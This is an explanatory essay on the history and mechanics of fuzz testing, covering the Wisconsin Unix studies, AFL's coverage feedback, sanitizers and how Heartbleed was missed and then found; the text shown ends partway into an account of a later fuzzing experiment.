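# What fuzzing found that nobody was looking for, and what it implies for AI capability testing

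## What is fuzzing, and how does it differ from testing to a specification and reviewing code?

Fuzzing, or fuzz testing, means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for signs of failure. Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison named the method in a project that began in 1988. Feeding random data to a program is an older idea, which *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) traces to the punch cards of the 1950s. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have since built fuzzing services, according to *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter that Miller co-wrote.

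Fuzzing became known for breaking programs that had already passed other checks, often with inputs that no person would have thought to type. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities (things an AI system can do that could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone trained or tested it for them) face a related difficulty, because they can't write a test for a capability that nobody has imagined.

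### Vulnerabilities, memory errors and parsers

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as leak data or run the attacker's code. A shared catalogue lists publicly known vulnerabilities by CVE number. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL.

Many vulnerabilities are memory errors. A program sets aside a block of memory, called a buffer, to hold some data, and in languages such as C nothing automatically stops faulty code from reading or writing past the buffer's end. Writing past the end can replace other data or even the program's instructions, while reading past it can expose the contents of adjacent memory. The error may also have no visible effect, and the program keeps running as usual.

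Parsers are a natural place to look for such errors. A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of raw data, such as a typed command or a network message. Strangers can send it anything, so its author has to allow for data that breaks the rules of the format.

### The oracle problem

A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs. Wheeler (2014) estimates in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that trying them all on one 4 GHz processor would take 13.5 sextillion years. Testers can therefore try only a sample, and they have to decide which inputs to include and how to tell whether the program handled them correctly. Whatever they use to detect that a run went wrong is called the oracle.

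In specification-based testing, the tester picks inputs and uses a description of what the program should do, such as its manual, to write down the required output for each. These expected outputs, called the oracle, can catch any kind of wrong answer that the description covers, but someone has to supply them. For a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, working out the right output for an arbitrary input is about as hard as writing a second compiler.

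Testers tend to end up with a limited number of cases, most of them sensible. Wheeler calls the result a "mostly-positive" test suite. It covers what should happen on correct input, because ordinary users complain when that goes wrong, but it hardly tests the malformed input that an attacker would send. Measuring which lines of code the tests run does not fix this, because if the programmer forgot to write a check, there is no line to report as untested.

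Code review avoids the sampling problem because a person reads the source code for mistakes without running it. Static analysis uses a tool to search the code for suspicious patterns, such as data from an untrusted source flowing into a risky operation. It can consider many possible inputs at once. However, most of these tools rely on rules of thumb to finish in a reasonable time, and Wheeler points out that most do not guarantee to find every flaw of even one kind.

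Fuzzing, like testing to a specification, tries a sample of inputs, but it does not check whether the outputs are correct. Miller's original oracle checked only whether the program crashed or hung (stopped responding). *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a Java compiler that would pass even if it printed the Gettysburg Address in Latin, so long as it did not crash. Nobody therefore has to know the correct output for any input, and a machine can run the tests unattended for as long as its owner likes.

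### The Wisconsin studies

On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Miller was logged in to his university's Unix system from home, over a telephone line and a modem without error correction. He expected noise on the line to insert stray characters into what he typed, but he did not expect them to crash standard programs. He offered the problem as a project in his graduate operating systems course. Three teams tried it, and only Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So's team succeeded.

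*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes a program named fuzz that produced random characters and a second program, ptyjig, that passed them to interactive software, such as text editors, that only accepts input from a terminal. Scripts ran each utility on twelve types of input, which varied in length (1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 bytes), in whether they included unprintable characters, and in whether they included the zero byte. If a run left a core file, the memory dump Unix writes after a crash, the script saved it with the input that caused the crash.

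The team tested 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, though they ran only one program on one of the versions. On each of the other six, between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung. The programs that failed included the editors vi and emacs and the command shell csh.

They then traced the causes of the crashes where they could get the source code. Errors with arrays and pointers (variables that hold a memory address) were among the most common. In cb, a program that tidies C code, a loop copied characters into a fixed-size array until it met a particular closing character, without checking whether the array was full. A programmer who expects normal text has little reason to worry about that loop.

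One of the six systems, IBM's AIX 1.1, had gone through commercial product testing, yet 12 of its 49 utilities failed, about the same rate as on the other systems. Miller and colleagues concluded from this that random input finds errors that traditional testing does not easily find. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on one product, and "commercially tested" can mean very different amounts of testing.

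Some of these errors were already known. In a message that McVoy (2022) quoted on a Unix history mailing list, Douglas McIlroy, an early Unix developer, recalled that his colleague Dennis Ritchie once fed a 2,000-character line to every program in the main command directory. Many crashed, but nobody was surprised and nobody fixed them. In *Has this been discussed on-list?*, McIlroy (2022) added that the Wisconsin study went well beyond this, because its varied random inputs could reveal problems other than the mishandling of overlong lines. In an informal survey of Miller's department, all but one respondent had encountered bugs that they never reported, and about two thirds of those bugs were serious.

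The academic reception was poor, and one reviewer suggested that Miller consider leaving computer science. *Communications of the ACM* published the paper in 1990, and the group kept repeating the experiment. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) reported failure rates of 15 to 43 percent on commercial versions of Unix and 9 percent on the freely distributed Linux. Many of the bugs from the first study were still there.

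By 2020 fuzzing was standard practice and far more elaborate tools existed, but Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2020) went back to the original method in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, using updated tools and the same oracle.

| Study | System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | VAX, Berkeley Unix | 85 | 25 | 29.4% |
| 1990 | Sun, SunOS | 83 | 21 | 25.3% |
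| 1990 | HP, Berkeley Unix | 75 | 25 | 33.3% |
| 1990 | Intel 386, Xenix | 55 | 16 | 29.1% |
| 1990 | IBM PS/2, AIX 1.1 | 49 | 12 | 24.5% |
| 1990 | Sequent, Dynix | 73 | 19 | 26.0% |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 9 | 12% |
| 2020 | macOS | 76 | 12 | 16% |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 | 19% |

The rates are lower than in 1990, but the 2020 figures for Linux and macOS exceed the group's earlier ones, which were 9 percent for Linux in 1995 and 7 percent for macOS in 2006. Some of that rise probably comes from longer test inputs. The 2020 inputs ran to about 100 million characters, against 100,000 bytes in the early studies, and three of the nine Linux failures needed more than a million characters. Without those three, the Linux rate is 8 percent, close to the 1995 figure. The same exclusion lowers the macOS rate to about 12 percent, still above the 2006 figure.

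Several of the bugs were very old. In ctags, which indexes a program's source code, two loops sit a few lines apart, and only one checks the size of its buffer. The unchecked loop appears to date from 1994, so anyone reading the file over the next 26 years or so could have compared the two.

### What each method misses

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, applied specification testing, code review and fuzzing in sequence to the same programs. An AI coding agent wrote new versions of ten Unix utilities from their manuals, deriving tests from each manual and writing code until the tests passed. Separate agents then audited the programs, first against the manual and then for security flaws, with access to static analysis tools. The researchers forbade fuzzing until the programs were finished, then fuzzed them alongside the standard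 human-written versions.

Fuzzing found 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written programs and 5 in the AI-written ones. The AI-written programs had already been through specification-based tests, repeated review and static analysis. Three of their five failures arose in existing libraries that they called. The other two were hangs in the new code, one when a calculator attempted a number with hundreds of thousands of digits and the other when an indexing program used a method that was far too slow for large files. Ten programs is a small sample, and the AI model may have seen the originals in training, but the five failures still occurred.

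The checks that ran before the fuzzing missed a different kind of defect, features that were absent or did nothing. The AI-written make, a tool that assembles software from its source files, passed all its agent-generated tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, yet at first could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. In the AI-written file viewer less, eleven command-line options did nothing, yet 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. Fuzzing would very likely have missed both defects too, because a program can lack a feature without crashing or hanging, for example by exiting with an error message.

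### Place, input and kind of failure

When people say that nobody was looking for a particular bug, they may mean that nobody was examining that part of the code, that nobody had tried that input, or that nobody's checks would have detected that kind of failure. A search can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another.

The harness, the small program that feeds generated input to the code under test, determines which code a fuzzer can reach, however well the fuzzer chooses its inputs. Without ptyjig, the 1990 study could not have tested vi. In 2026 Shafique and colleagues also ran AFL++, a modern fuzzer that uses a record of which code each input reaches to choose what to try next, but its harness could not supply the terminal that less requires. The old Wisconsin tools could supply one, and they found three crashes in the human-written version of less.

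Fuzzing depends least on people's expectations in its choice of inputs. In 2020 the parser generator bison hung on a file that contained a single carriage return. The 2026 tests crashed the human-written shell dash with the string `<<$(<<x)`, which opens one block of quoted text while the shell is still reading the marker that should end another. These inputs are short, and people had used the programs and read their code for years, but nobody has an ordinary reason to type them. People still set limits on the search, such as the maximum input length, and the Linux failures appeared only above a million characters.

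Classic fuzzing detects only a narrow range of failures, and reading the code can reveal others. One of the auditing agents in the 2026 experiment noticed that the file-transfer program tnftp could print a remote server's replies directly to the user's terminal. A malicious server could therefore send control sequences that the terminal would obey. This doesn't cause a crash, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would miss it however many inputs it tried.

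A narrow oracle, such as one that detects only crashes, can still lead people to an unfamiliar cause. In the 1990 study, the random string `!o%8f` crashed csh on one system. The shell interpreted the string as a request to repeat an earlier command, found no such command, and built an error message containing the string. It then passed the message to a printing function that treats a percent sign as an instruction to fetch another value, but there was no other value to fetch. Miller and colleagues classified the mistake under "interaction effects" and thought it was perhaps one of their most interesting finds. Security researchers later called it a format string vulnerability. The fuzzer had recorded an ordinary crash, and a person needed the source code to see that the cause was unusual.

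The three questions therefore need separate answers for each famous find. Wheeler describes Heartbleed as a well-known kind of weakness in a library that many tools routinely examined, so the place was not obscure. The input was a message in a form that normal use does not produce. The failure was a read past the end of a buffer, which need not crash anything, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes can miss it. Wheeler lists traditional fuzzing among the methods that would have missed Heartbleed, and fuzzing with added memory checks among those that could have found it.

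## How does a coverage-guided fuzzer reach inputs nobody thought of?

The Wisconsin scripts saved an input only if it crashed the program. If a random string passed a parser's first check and failed the second, the scripts discarded it and generated the next string from scratch. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps any input that makes the program run new code and builds further inputs from it. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* explains that a fuzzer that watches only for crashes cannot do this, because it cannot detect how the program behaves differently on two inputs that don't crash it.

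The best-known tool of this kind is American fuzzy lop (AFL). Michal Zalewski wrote it at Google, and his README, *american fuzzy lop*, carries copyright dates from 2013 to 2016. His design document survives as *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* in AFL++, a later version of AFL that other programmers maintain. In it he describes AFL as a collection of hacks that worked in practice, not as an application of any theory.

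### AFL's loop

The user gives AFL a program and at least one seed, an example input to start from. The seeds form the beginning of the corpus, the set of inputs that AFL has kept. AFL then repeats the following steps for as long as the user lets it run:

1. Pick an input from the corpus and trim it.
2. Make many altered copies and run the program on each one.
3. Record which parts of the program each copy reached.
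4. Save the copies that crash the program, add to the corpus any others that did something new, and discard the rest.

To make the third step possible, AFL adds a few instructions at each branch point when it compiles the program. A branch point is a place where execution can go one way or another, and the stretch of code between two branch points is a block. With simpler variable names than Zalewski's, the added instructions amount to three lines:

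```
here = RANDOM_BLOCK_ID;
table[here ^ previous]++;
previous = here >> 1;
```

The first line loads a random number that the compiler assigned to the current block. The second line combines it with the previous block's number by a bit-by-bit exclusive-or, then adds one to the counter at the resulting position in a 64 kB table that the program shares with the fuzzer. Each counter therefore stands for a pair of blocks that ran one after the other. The third line shifts the current number's bits one place to the right and stores the result for next time. Without the shift, block A followed by block B would increment the same counter as B followed by A, and every block that loops straight back to itself would increment counter zero.

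Recording pairs of blocks gives AFL more information than recording single blocks. A run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a run through A, B, D, C, E reach the same five blocks, but only the second contains the pairs BD, DC and CE. Zalewski chose pairs because vulnerabilities come more often from an unexpected transition between blocks than from reaching a new block.

The table also holds a rough count of how often each pair occurred. AFL sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. If a loop that ran once now runs twice, the count moves to another bucket and AFL keeps the input. A change from 47 rounds to 48 stays within a bucket, so AFL ignores it. The counts help with bugs like the unchecked copying loop in cb, because an input that makes such a loop run a few more times can become the starting point for one that makes it run many more.

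AFL keeps an input if it reaches a new pair or changes a count, rather than comparing whole paths through the program. Suppose it has already seen the pairs AB, BC, CA, CD and DE. A run that goes around A, B and C three times before reaching D and E contains no new pair, so AFL would keep it only for its counts. If AFL kept every distinct path, a program with loops would have a practically unlimited number of them, and they would fill the corpus. The corpus grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs for most programs. About 10 to 30 percent of them were kept for reaching a new pair, and the rest for changing a count.

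Because the table is small, two different pairs can share a counter, and AFL may then fail to recognize a new pair and discard a useful input. Zalewski estimates that about 7 percent of pairs collide in a program with 10,000 branch points and 30 percent in one with 50,000. He accepted these collisions because AFL can check a table of that size in microseconds.

AFL changes its inputs in mostly crude ways. It first works through each file in order, flipping bits, adding and subtracting small numbers, and inserting integers that often cause trouble, such as zero and the largest value that fits in a variable. Then it applies several random changes at once and splices pieces of different inputs together. It generally doesn't try to predict what each change will do. The list of troublesome integers is one of the few parts of the process based on programmers' experience of past bugs.

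The remaining steps keep the loop fast. AFL trims a file by deleting pieces whose removal leaves the counters unchanged, which typically saves 5 to 20 percent. From time to time it also picks a small, fast input that reaches each pair, and it gives most of its effort to this subset, which is usually five to ten times smaller than the whole corpus. By default it abandons any run that takes more than about five times as long as a normal one. These steps favour short inputs, so AFL is probably poorly suited to finding failures like those in the 2020 Wisconsin study that needed more than a million characters.

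### What the feedback adds

Zalewski fuzzed GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes (a diff) to a text file, to test how much each part of AFL's design contributes. The seed was a dummy text file that was not a diff. In the blind run, AFL used no feedback but made about as many attempts as in the guided runs.

| Feedback | Blocks reached | Pairs reached | Most advanced input generated |
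|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed file only) | 156 | 163 | – |
| Blind fuzzing | 228 | 265 | First four bytes of a context diff |
| New blocks | 855 | 1,130 | Almost valid RCS diff |
| New pairs | 1,452 | 2,070 | Context diff with one chunk |
| New pairs and counts (AFL) | 1,765 | 2,597 | Context diff with four chunks |

Patch accepts context and RCS diffs, among other formats, and nobody had described either format to the fuzzer. AFL reached nearly eight times as many blocks as blind fuzzing. The advantage shrank in a similar experiment that started from a valid diff and used only simple, sequential changes, where AFL reached 1,452 blocks and blind fuzzing 1,101. AFL found the only crash in that experiment. Zalewski was testing his own tool on a single program and gave no figures for repeated runs, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap in the table.

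Zalewski described a more striking result of the same feedback in a blog post that November, *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He made a text file containing only the word "hello" and had AFL feed it to djpeg, a program that expects a JPEG image. djpeg rejected the file immediately. Within about a millisecond, AFL tried changing the first byte to 0xff (255), the value with which every JPEG begins. djpeg still rejected the file but ran slightly different code, so AFL kept the altered copy. Working from that copy, AFL soon found the second byte of the JPEG header, 0xd8. After several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, which took about six hours on an eight-core machine, it had a valid image, a blank grey strip 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

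A traditional fuzzer would have had essentially no chance of doing this, because it would have needed to get dozens of random changes right at once. AFL could get them right one at a time, because it kept the result of each successful change. It then used the image as a seed to produce many different pictures, each of which opened a new path through the code. Zalewski argued that a fuzzer could find little-used features of a format this way, such as progressive JPEGs, even if nobody had supplied an example.

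### The cost of a four-byte check

The JPEG experiment worked because djpeg checks its input in small pieces. Many programs instead look for a "magic value", a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies a file type, and some compare the whole sequence in one step. One of Zalewski's examples is a test of whether a four-byte field equals 0x12345678. An input with three of the four bytes right takes the same branch as an input with none right, so AFL detects no progress and discards both.

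Four bytes have 256^4, or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses at random needs about that many tries on average to find a specific one. If the program checks one byte at a time and moves to a new branch after each correct one, a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the input with the right first byte, then looks for the second, and so on. That takes about 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 in all.

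The figure of 1,024 assumes that the fuzzer always alters the right byte. *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, by Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury, models coverage-guided fuzzing as a sequence of such chance steps. Slides on the paper use the example of a program that crashes on the four characters "bad!" and give a minimum of 2^12, or 4,096, tries. The extra factor of four would be expected if the fuzzer also has to pick the right one of four positions each time.

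| How the program checks four bytes | Average tries | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4,294,967,296 | About 50 days |
| One at a time, fuzzer alters the right byte | 1,024 | About 1 second |
| One at a time, fuzzer alters a random byte | 4,096 | About 4 seconds |

A real fuzzer would take longer than the lower rows suggest, because it divides its time among all the inputs in its corpus. Böhme and colleagues observed that most of the inputs such a fuzzer generates follow the same few common paths. The first row is a little pessimistic for simple programs, some of which AFL can run billions of times a day on one machine.

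*Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) tests a case that is hard for coverage-guided fuzzers. AFL ran for 12 hours on a small function with five possible paths, one of which required a particular 32-bit number. It generated about 311 million inputs and found the other four paths. If each input had been a random guess at the number, the chance of success would have been about 7 percent. The paper's own fuzzer, which can steer inputs towards satisfying narrow checks like this, covered all five paths in 0.27 seconds with 372 inputs.

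The difference is much larger for longer sequences. XML, a text format for structured data, has a section that opens with the nine characters `<![CDATA[`. At 1,000 guesses a second, hitting those nine bytes at random would take about 150 billion years, and Zalewski did not expect AFL to find them. In another post, *afl-fuzz* (2014), he reported starting AFL on an XML reader with the seed `<a b="c">d</a>` and finding a complete CDATA section among the results two days later. In the saved inputs, the opening sequence grew one character at a time: `<![`, then `<![C`, then `<![CD`.

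He offered two explanations. AFL has the compiler optimise aggressively, which can turn a short text comparison into a series of single-character comparisons. The XML library's developers had also written some comparisons one character at a time, presumably for speed. Neither was done to help a fuzzer. To reach an input, AFL needs a chain of intermediate inputs, each of which makes the program do something it has not done before. The way a programmer or compiler laid out a comparison can supply that chain or remove it, so whether AFL can reach an input has little to do with how strange the input looks to a person.

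### Making silent errors visible

AFL uses coverage to decide which inputs to keep, but coverage doesn't show whether a run went wrong. If AFL detects failures only through crashes, it can trigger a silent memory error and then keep the input without reporting a bug, or discard it. Sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler builds into a program, turn such errors into crashes.

The most widely used is AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. For every eight bytes of the program's memory, it keeps one "shadow" byte that records which of the eight the program may use (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, *AddressSanitizer*, 2012). Zero means all of them, a number *k* from 1 to 7 means only the first *k*, and a negative number means none. Before each read or write, the added code divides the address by eight and adds a fixed offset to find the shadow byte. If the shadow byte forbids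 the access, the program stops with an error report.

A ten-byte buffer has shadow bytes 0 and 2, because all eight bytes of the first group are usable but only the first two of the next group are. If faulty code tries to read the eleventh byte, which is the third byte of the second group, the program stops at that instruction.

The record is useful only if the memory around a buffer is off limits, so AddressSanitizer places a strip of forbidden memory, called a redzone, on each side. When the program releases memory, AddressSanitizer also marks it as forbidden and delays its reuse. This catches another common error, use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released.

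Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 73 percent on average and raised memory use to 3.37 times the original. Valgrind, an older tool that needs no recompiling and looks for a somewhat different set of errors, slowed the same benchmarks about twentyfold. LLVM, the compiler project that distributes AddressSanitizer, reported a slowdown of 1.5 to 4 times for server programs in slides from 2011, and its current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives 2 as typical. With a twofold slowdown, a fuzzer that managed 1,000 runs a second would manage 500. The byte-by-byte search for a magic value would then take two seconds instead of one, and the one-step search would take 100 days instead of 50.

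Google began testing Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, with AddressSanitizer in May 2011. In ten months the tool found more than 300 previously unknown bugs, including 210 use-after-free errors and 73 heap buffer overflows. The two main sources of these reports were fuzzing and regular runs of Chromium's existing tests. Those tests had already been triggering memory errors, but they passed because nothing checked for them.

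AddressSanitizer misses some memory errors too. If a program writes to position 500 of a 100-byte array, the write may jump over the redzone and land in another buffer that the program is allowed to use. A use-after-free can go undetected if the program has since released so much memory that the sanitizer has allowed the old block back into use. AddressSanitizer also doesn't look for reads of memory that the program has never filled in. MemorySanitizer does, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as some integer overflows. A tester often has to choose among these tools or run several copies of the program with different sanitizers.

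### libFuzzer and AFL++

libFuzzer, which also belongs to the LLVM project, applies the same idea to libraries, collections of code that other programs call. The harness is a short function, written by the user, that takes an array of bytes and passes it to the library. libFuzzer then calls this function over and over inside a single running program, which saves the time AFL spends on starting a new copy for each input. In return, the harness has to meet some conditions. It must not exit, whatever the input, and it should behave the same way each time. One XML library, for instance, uses random numbers in its internal tables, so a fuzzer can take two nearly identical inputs for very different ones and fill its corpus with duplicates.

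LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation has a toy example that fails only if the input begins with "HI!". Guessing those three characters blindly would take about 16.8 million tries. In the sample log, libFuzzer added inputs to its corpus at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and hit the failure shortly after. It also intercepts comparisons and uses the values on both sides to guide how it changes inputs, which helps with checks that a program makes in one step. Its original developers have moved on to another fuzzer, Centipede, and libFuzzer now receives little beyond bug fixes.

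Zalewski stopped updating AFL, and its home page now points users to AFL++. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020) explain in *AFL++* that they started from AFL because it had gone 18 months without maintenance while researchers and users made many separate improvements to it. AFL++ combines a number of these in one tool, and several of them deal with magic values.

One option rewrites the program as it compiles, splitting a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons. This deliberately creates the situation that produced the CDATA section by accident. According to its documentation, AFL++ leaves this option off by default. Another method, RedQueen, works because programs often compare input bytes directly with a fixed value. AFL++ records both sides of the comparison, searches the input for bytes that match one side, and overwrites them with the other. To make the right bytes easier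 to find, it first replaces as much of the input as it can with random data without changing the program's path. If the program checks for 0x12345678, this method can supply that value almost at once. Users can also describe valid input to AFL++, for example with a list of keywords.

Fioraldi and colleagues compared several configurations on FuzzBench, a Google service that runs fuzzers on 21 programs for about a day, repeating each run about 20 times. In libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, only the configurations with RedQueen got far into the code. In libxml2, an XML library, RedQueen had almost no effect, and the best results came from recording sequences of four blocks instead of pairs. MOpt, a method that adjusts how often the fuzzer uses each kind of change, did very well on some programs and badly on others. The researchers discuss nine of the 21 programs, chosen because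 their results stood out, so these cases illustrate how much the programs differ but don't show each method's average gain. Two fuzzers with the same seed and running time can still explore quite different parts of a program, depending on which obstacles it contains.

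## Could fuzzing have found Heartbleed before it was disclosed?

Fuzzing found Heartbleed only about four days before its public disclosure on 7 April 2014, and a Google engineer had already found it by reading the code. By then, the bug had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose fuzzer could have found it during those years, because everyone who has tried since already knew it was there.

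### An unchecked length

OpenSSL implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. A TLS heartbeat is a short message that one side sends to check that the other is still connected, and the other side replies with a copy of its contents. The message has a one-byte type, a two-byte length, a payload that should match that length, and at least 16 bytes of padding.

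Miller, Kupsch and colleagues (2016), in *Dealing with Code That Is Opaque to Static Analysis*, go through the faulty code line by line. Three of its lines matter most:

```
n2s(p, payload);
buffer = OPENSSL_malloc(1+2+payload+padding);
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
```

The first line reads the length field into a variable called `payload`. The second sets aside enough memory for a reply of that length. The third copies that many bytes from the request into the reply. The code never compares the stated length with the amount of data that arrived. If a message contains the word "bird" but gives its length as 500 bytes, the server sends back "bird" followed by whatever came after it in memory.

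A two-byte field can hold numbers up to 65,535, so each request could extract about 64 KB of memory, and an attacker could repeat the request indefinitely. That memory might contain passwords or the server's private encryption key. The reply buffer is always large enough, so the copy overwrites nothing and the server keeps running normally.

The fix was a single check, `if (1+2+payload+16 > s->s3->rrec.length)`, which makes the program silently discard the message if the condition is true. The left side is the smallest possible size of a heartbeat with that payload length, and the right side is the size of the data that arrived.

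Robin Seggelmann, a German developer, admitted to The Register (2014) that he had introduced the error by accident. According to Schneier's *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), he was then a graduate student and unpaid volunteer, and a British consultant approved his change. The code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012.

### Why the usual checks missed it

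OpenSSL's tests, like most test suites, concentrated on correct input. Testing OpenSSL against other TLS software would not have helped, because that software would also have tried to send correct messages. Wheeler argues that thorough negative testing, in which the tester writes cases that the program should reject, would have exposed the bug immediately. One such case would be a heartbeat with the wrong length. The program should not reply to it, so any reply would have failed the test.

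Static analysis had a better chance in principle, because one of its standard techniques, taint analysis, traces untrusted data to risky operations. Miller and colleagues tried several tools on the vulnerable code, and none reported the bug. The researchers also knew of no tool that had reported it before disclosure.

The analysers had difficulty following the length through OpenSSL's code. Paul Anderson of GrammaTech ran the company's analyser, CodeSonar, as soon as he heard about the bug, and it found nothing. In GrammaTech's *Finding Heartbleed with CodeSonar*, he attributes this to long paths through the code, many levels of indirection, and calls whose target function is determined only when the program runs. The computer scientist John Regehr and his students went through the 151 defects that Coverity's analyser listed in OpenSSL, and Heartbleed was not among them.

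Several of these tools could find the bug after their makers had studied it:

| Tool | Result on Heartbleed | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Coverity | Missed, later found | A new rule about byte-swapping |
| CodeSonar | Missed, later found | Taint tracking that was normally too slow, applied to the right part of the code |
| Klocwork | Missed in its normal configuration, later found | Extra information about OpenSSL |
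| CQual++ | Reportedly found | No special configuration |

Network messages store a number's bytes in the opposite order from most computers, so a program has to swap them before using the number. Swaps are rare elsewhere, so Coverity's improved analyser treats a swapped number as probably untrusted. Coverity's engineers had seen little hope of a solution before they thought of this, according to Black Duck's *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*. The rule is clever but narrow, and Wheeler expects it to catch only Heartbleed and a few very similar bugs. He also gives GrammaTech no credit for its later result, because a tool adds little if its user must first know where the problem is.

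The claim for CQual++, a free research tool, is the only one that involves no adjustment. It comes from an unnamed employee of a government laboratory, who wrote to one of the tool's developers eleven days after the disclosure. The employee found the tool somewhat hard to run and interpret, which may explain why nobody had used it on OpenSSL earlier.

Ordinary fuzzers failed mainly because the bug seldom causes a crash, but some may also never have triggered it. Sulley, for example, builds messages from a description of the protocol and by default fills in each length field correctly, so it could have sent any number of heartbeats without ever including the false length that triggers the bug.

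### The memory allocator

For a few weeks there seemed to be another obstacle. AddressSanitizer relies on a program requesting memory in the usual way. If a program takes one large block from the system and divides it up itself, AddressSanitizer protects only the edges of that block.

OpenSSL has its own memory allocator, and in April 2014 James Kupsch and Barton Miller reported that it divided large blocks in this way. That would have hidden Heartbleed from memory checkers, and Wheeler's essay at first repeated the claim. Wheeler and Chris Rohlf, who wrote a detailed account of the allocator, then examined the code independently and found that it doesn't divide blocks this way. It keeps released buffers for reuse, which can hide other errors such as use-after-free, but it gets each new buffer from the system separately. Kupsch and Miller corrected their paper in May.

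Christopher Celi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this directly that July. He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1e with AddressSanitizer and sent it a normal heartbeat, which caused no trouble, and then a malicious one. The program stopped at once and reported an invalid read of 65,535 bytes. Valgrind also detected it. Celi and his colleague Apostol Vassilev later argued in *Avoiding Catastrophes in Cyberspace through Smarter Testing* (Vassilev and Celi, 2014) that existing methods could prevent such bugs. However, Celi already knew what message to send, so his test showed that the tools could detect the bug, but not whether a fuzzer would have produced the input that triggered it.

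### How people found it

Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the bug by auditing OpenSSL's TLS code line by line. He gave his first interview about it six months later, to the *Risky Business* podcast (Gray and Boileau, *Neel Mehta on Heartbleed, Shellshock*). According to a press report on the interview, reprinted in Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014), he called the work "laborious". He had started it because two recent bugs in other TLS software, Apple's "goto fail" in February and one in the GnuTLS library in March, made him curious about the state of such code.

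Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found the bug with Defensics, its commercial fuzzer. Defensics contains a model of each protocol it tests, so it can generate messages that are valid except for a chosen fault, such as a heartbeat with the wrong length. Codenomicon's engineers were adding a feature called SafeGuard, which examines the replies for signs of trouble, so that Defensics could detect bugs that didn't cause a crash.

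The idea for SafeGuard came from a 2012 vulnerability that involved a faulty check of a digital signature. An engineer realized that a fuzzer could catch such bugs if it could tell that a server had skipped a stage of the protocol. The team then added other checks, and two of them worked together on Heartbleed:

1. Before the test, SafeGuard recorded the sizes of requests and replies in normal exchanges. During fuzzing, it raised a warning if a reply was unusually large for its request.
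2. If the reply was large enough, SafeGuard searched it for suspicious content, using measures such as how random the data looked and whether it contained certain strings.

Heartbleed triggered the size warning first and then an alarm about the content. *Diary of a Heartbleed* (2017), published by Synopsys, which had absorbed Codenomicon, explains that the engineers chose OpenSSL 1.0.1f and GnuTLS 3.2.12 to try out the new feature. A product manager called the testing of open-source software a "by-product" and said a person would have had great difficulty spotting the oversized replies among hundreds of thousands of lines of test logs.

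The sources disagree on the dates by a day or so. Schneier places Mehta's discovery around 21 March and his report to OpenSSL on 1 April. The most precise account of Codenomicon's discovery comes from Jussi Eronen of the Finnish cyber security centre, to which the company reported the bug. His *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160* (Eronen, 2014) puts it at about 09:30 Finnish time on 3 April, and *Heartbleed* (Sovanto, 2014), a set of slides by a colleague, gives the same day. That was 23:30 on 2 April in California, which is probably why Wheeler gives 2 April. *Heartbleed Disclosure Timeline Revealed*, bennyboy64's summary of a newspaper timeline, gives 23:30 Pacific time on 3 April, which looks like the same moment with the time converted but not the date.

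Some later accounts also get the method wrong. *The Fuzzing Files*, published by ForAllSecure, which sells a fuzzer, credits both teams' finds to fuzzing, although it also quotes Mehta on his line-by-line audit. Mehta made the first of the two discoveries through code review, the same method that had missed the bug in 2011. But he had a reason to suspect this kind of software, and he read far more slowly than someone approving a routine change is likely to.

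### Boeck's experiment

Wheeler's essay argued that fuzzing with a memory checker could have found Heartbleed, but nobody had shown a fuzzer doing so without knowledge of the protocol. Hanno Boeck, a journalist and security researcher, tried it with AFL and published the result on the first anniversary of the disclosure. In *How Heartbleed could've been found* (Boeck, 2015), he says he tried to use no specific knowledge of the bug and to build a setup that someone without that knowledge might build.

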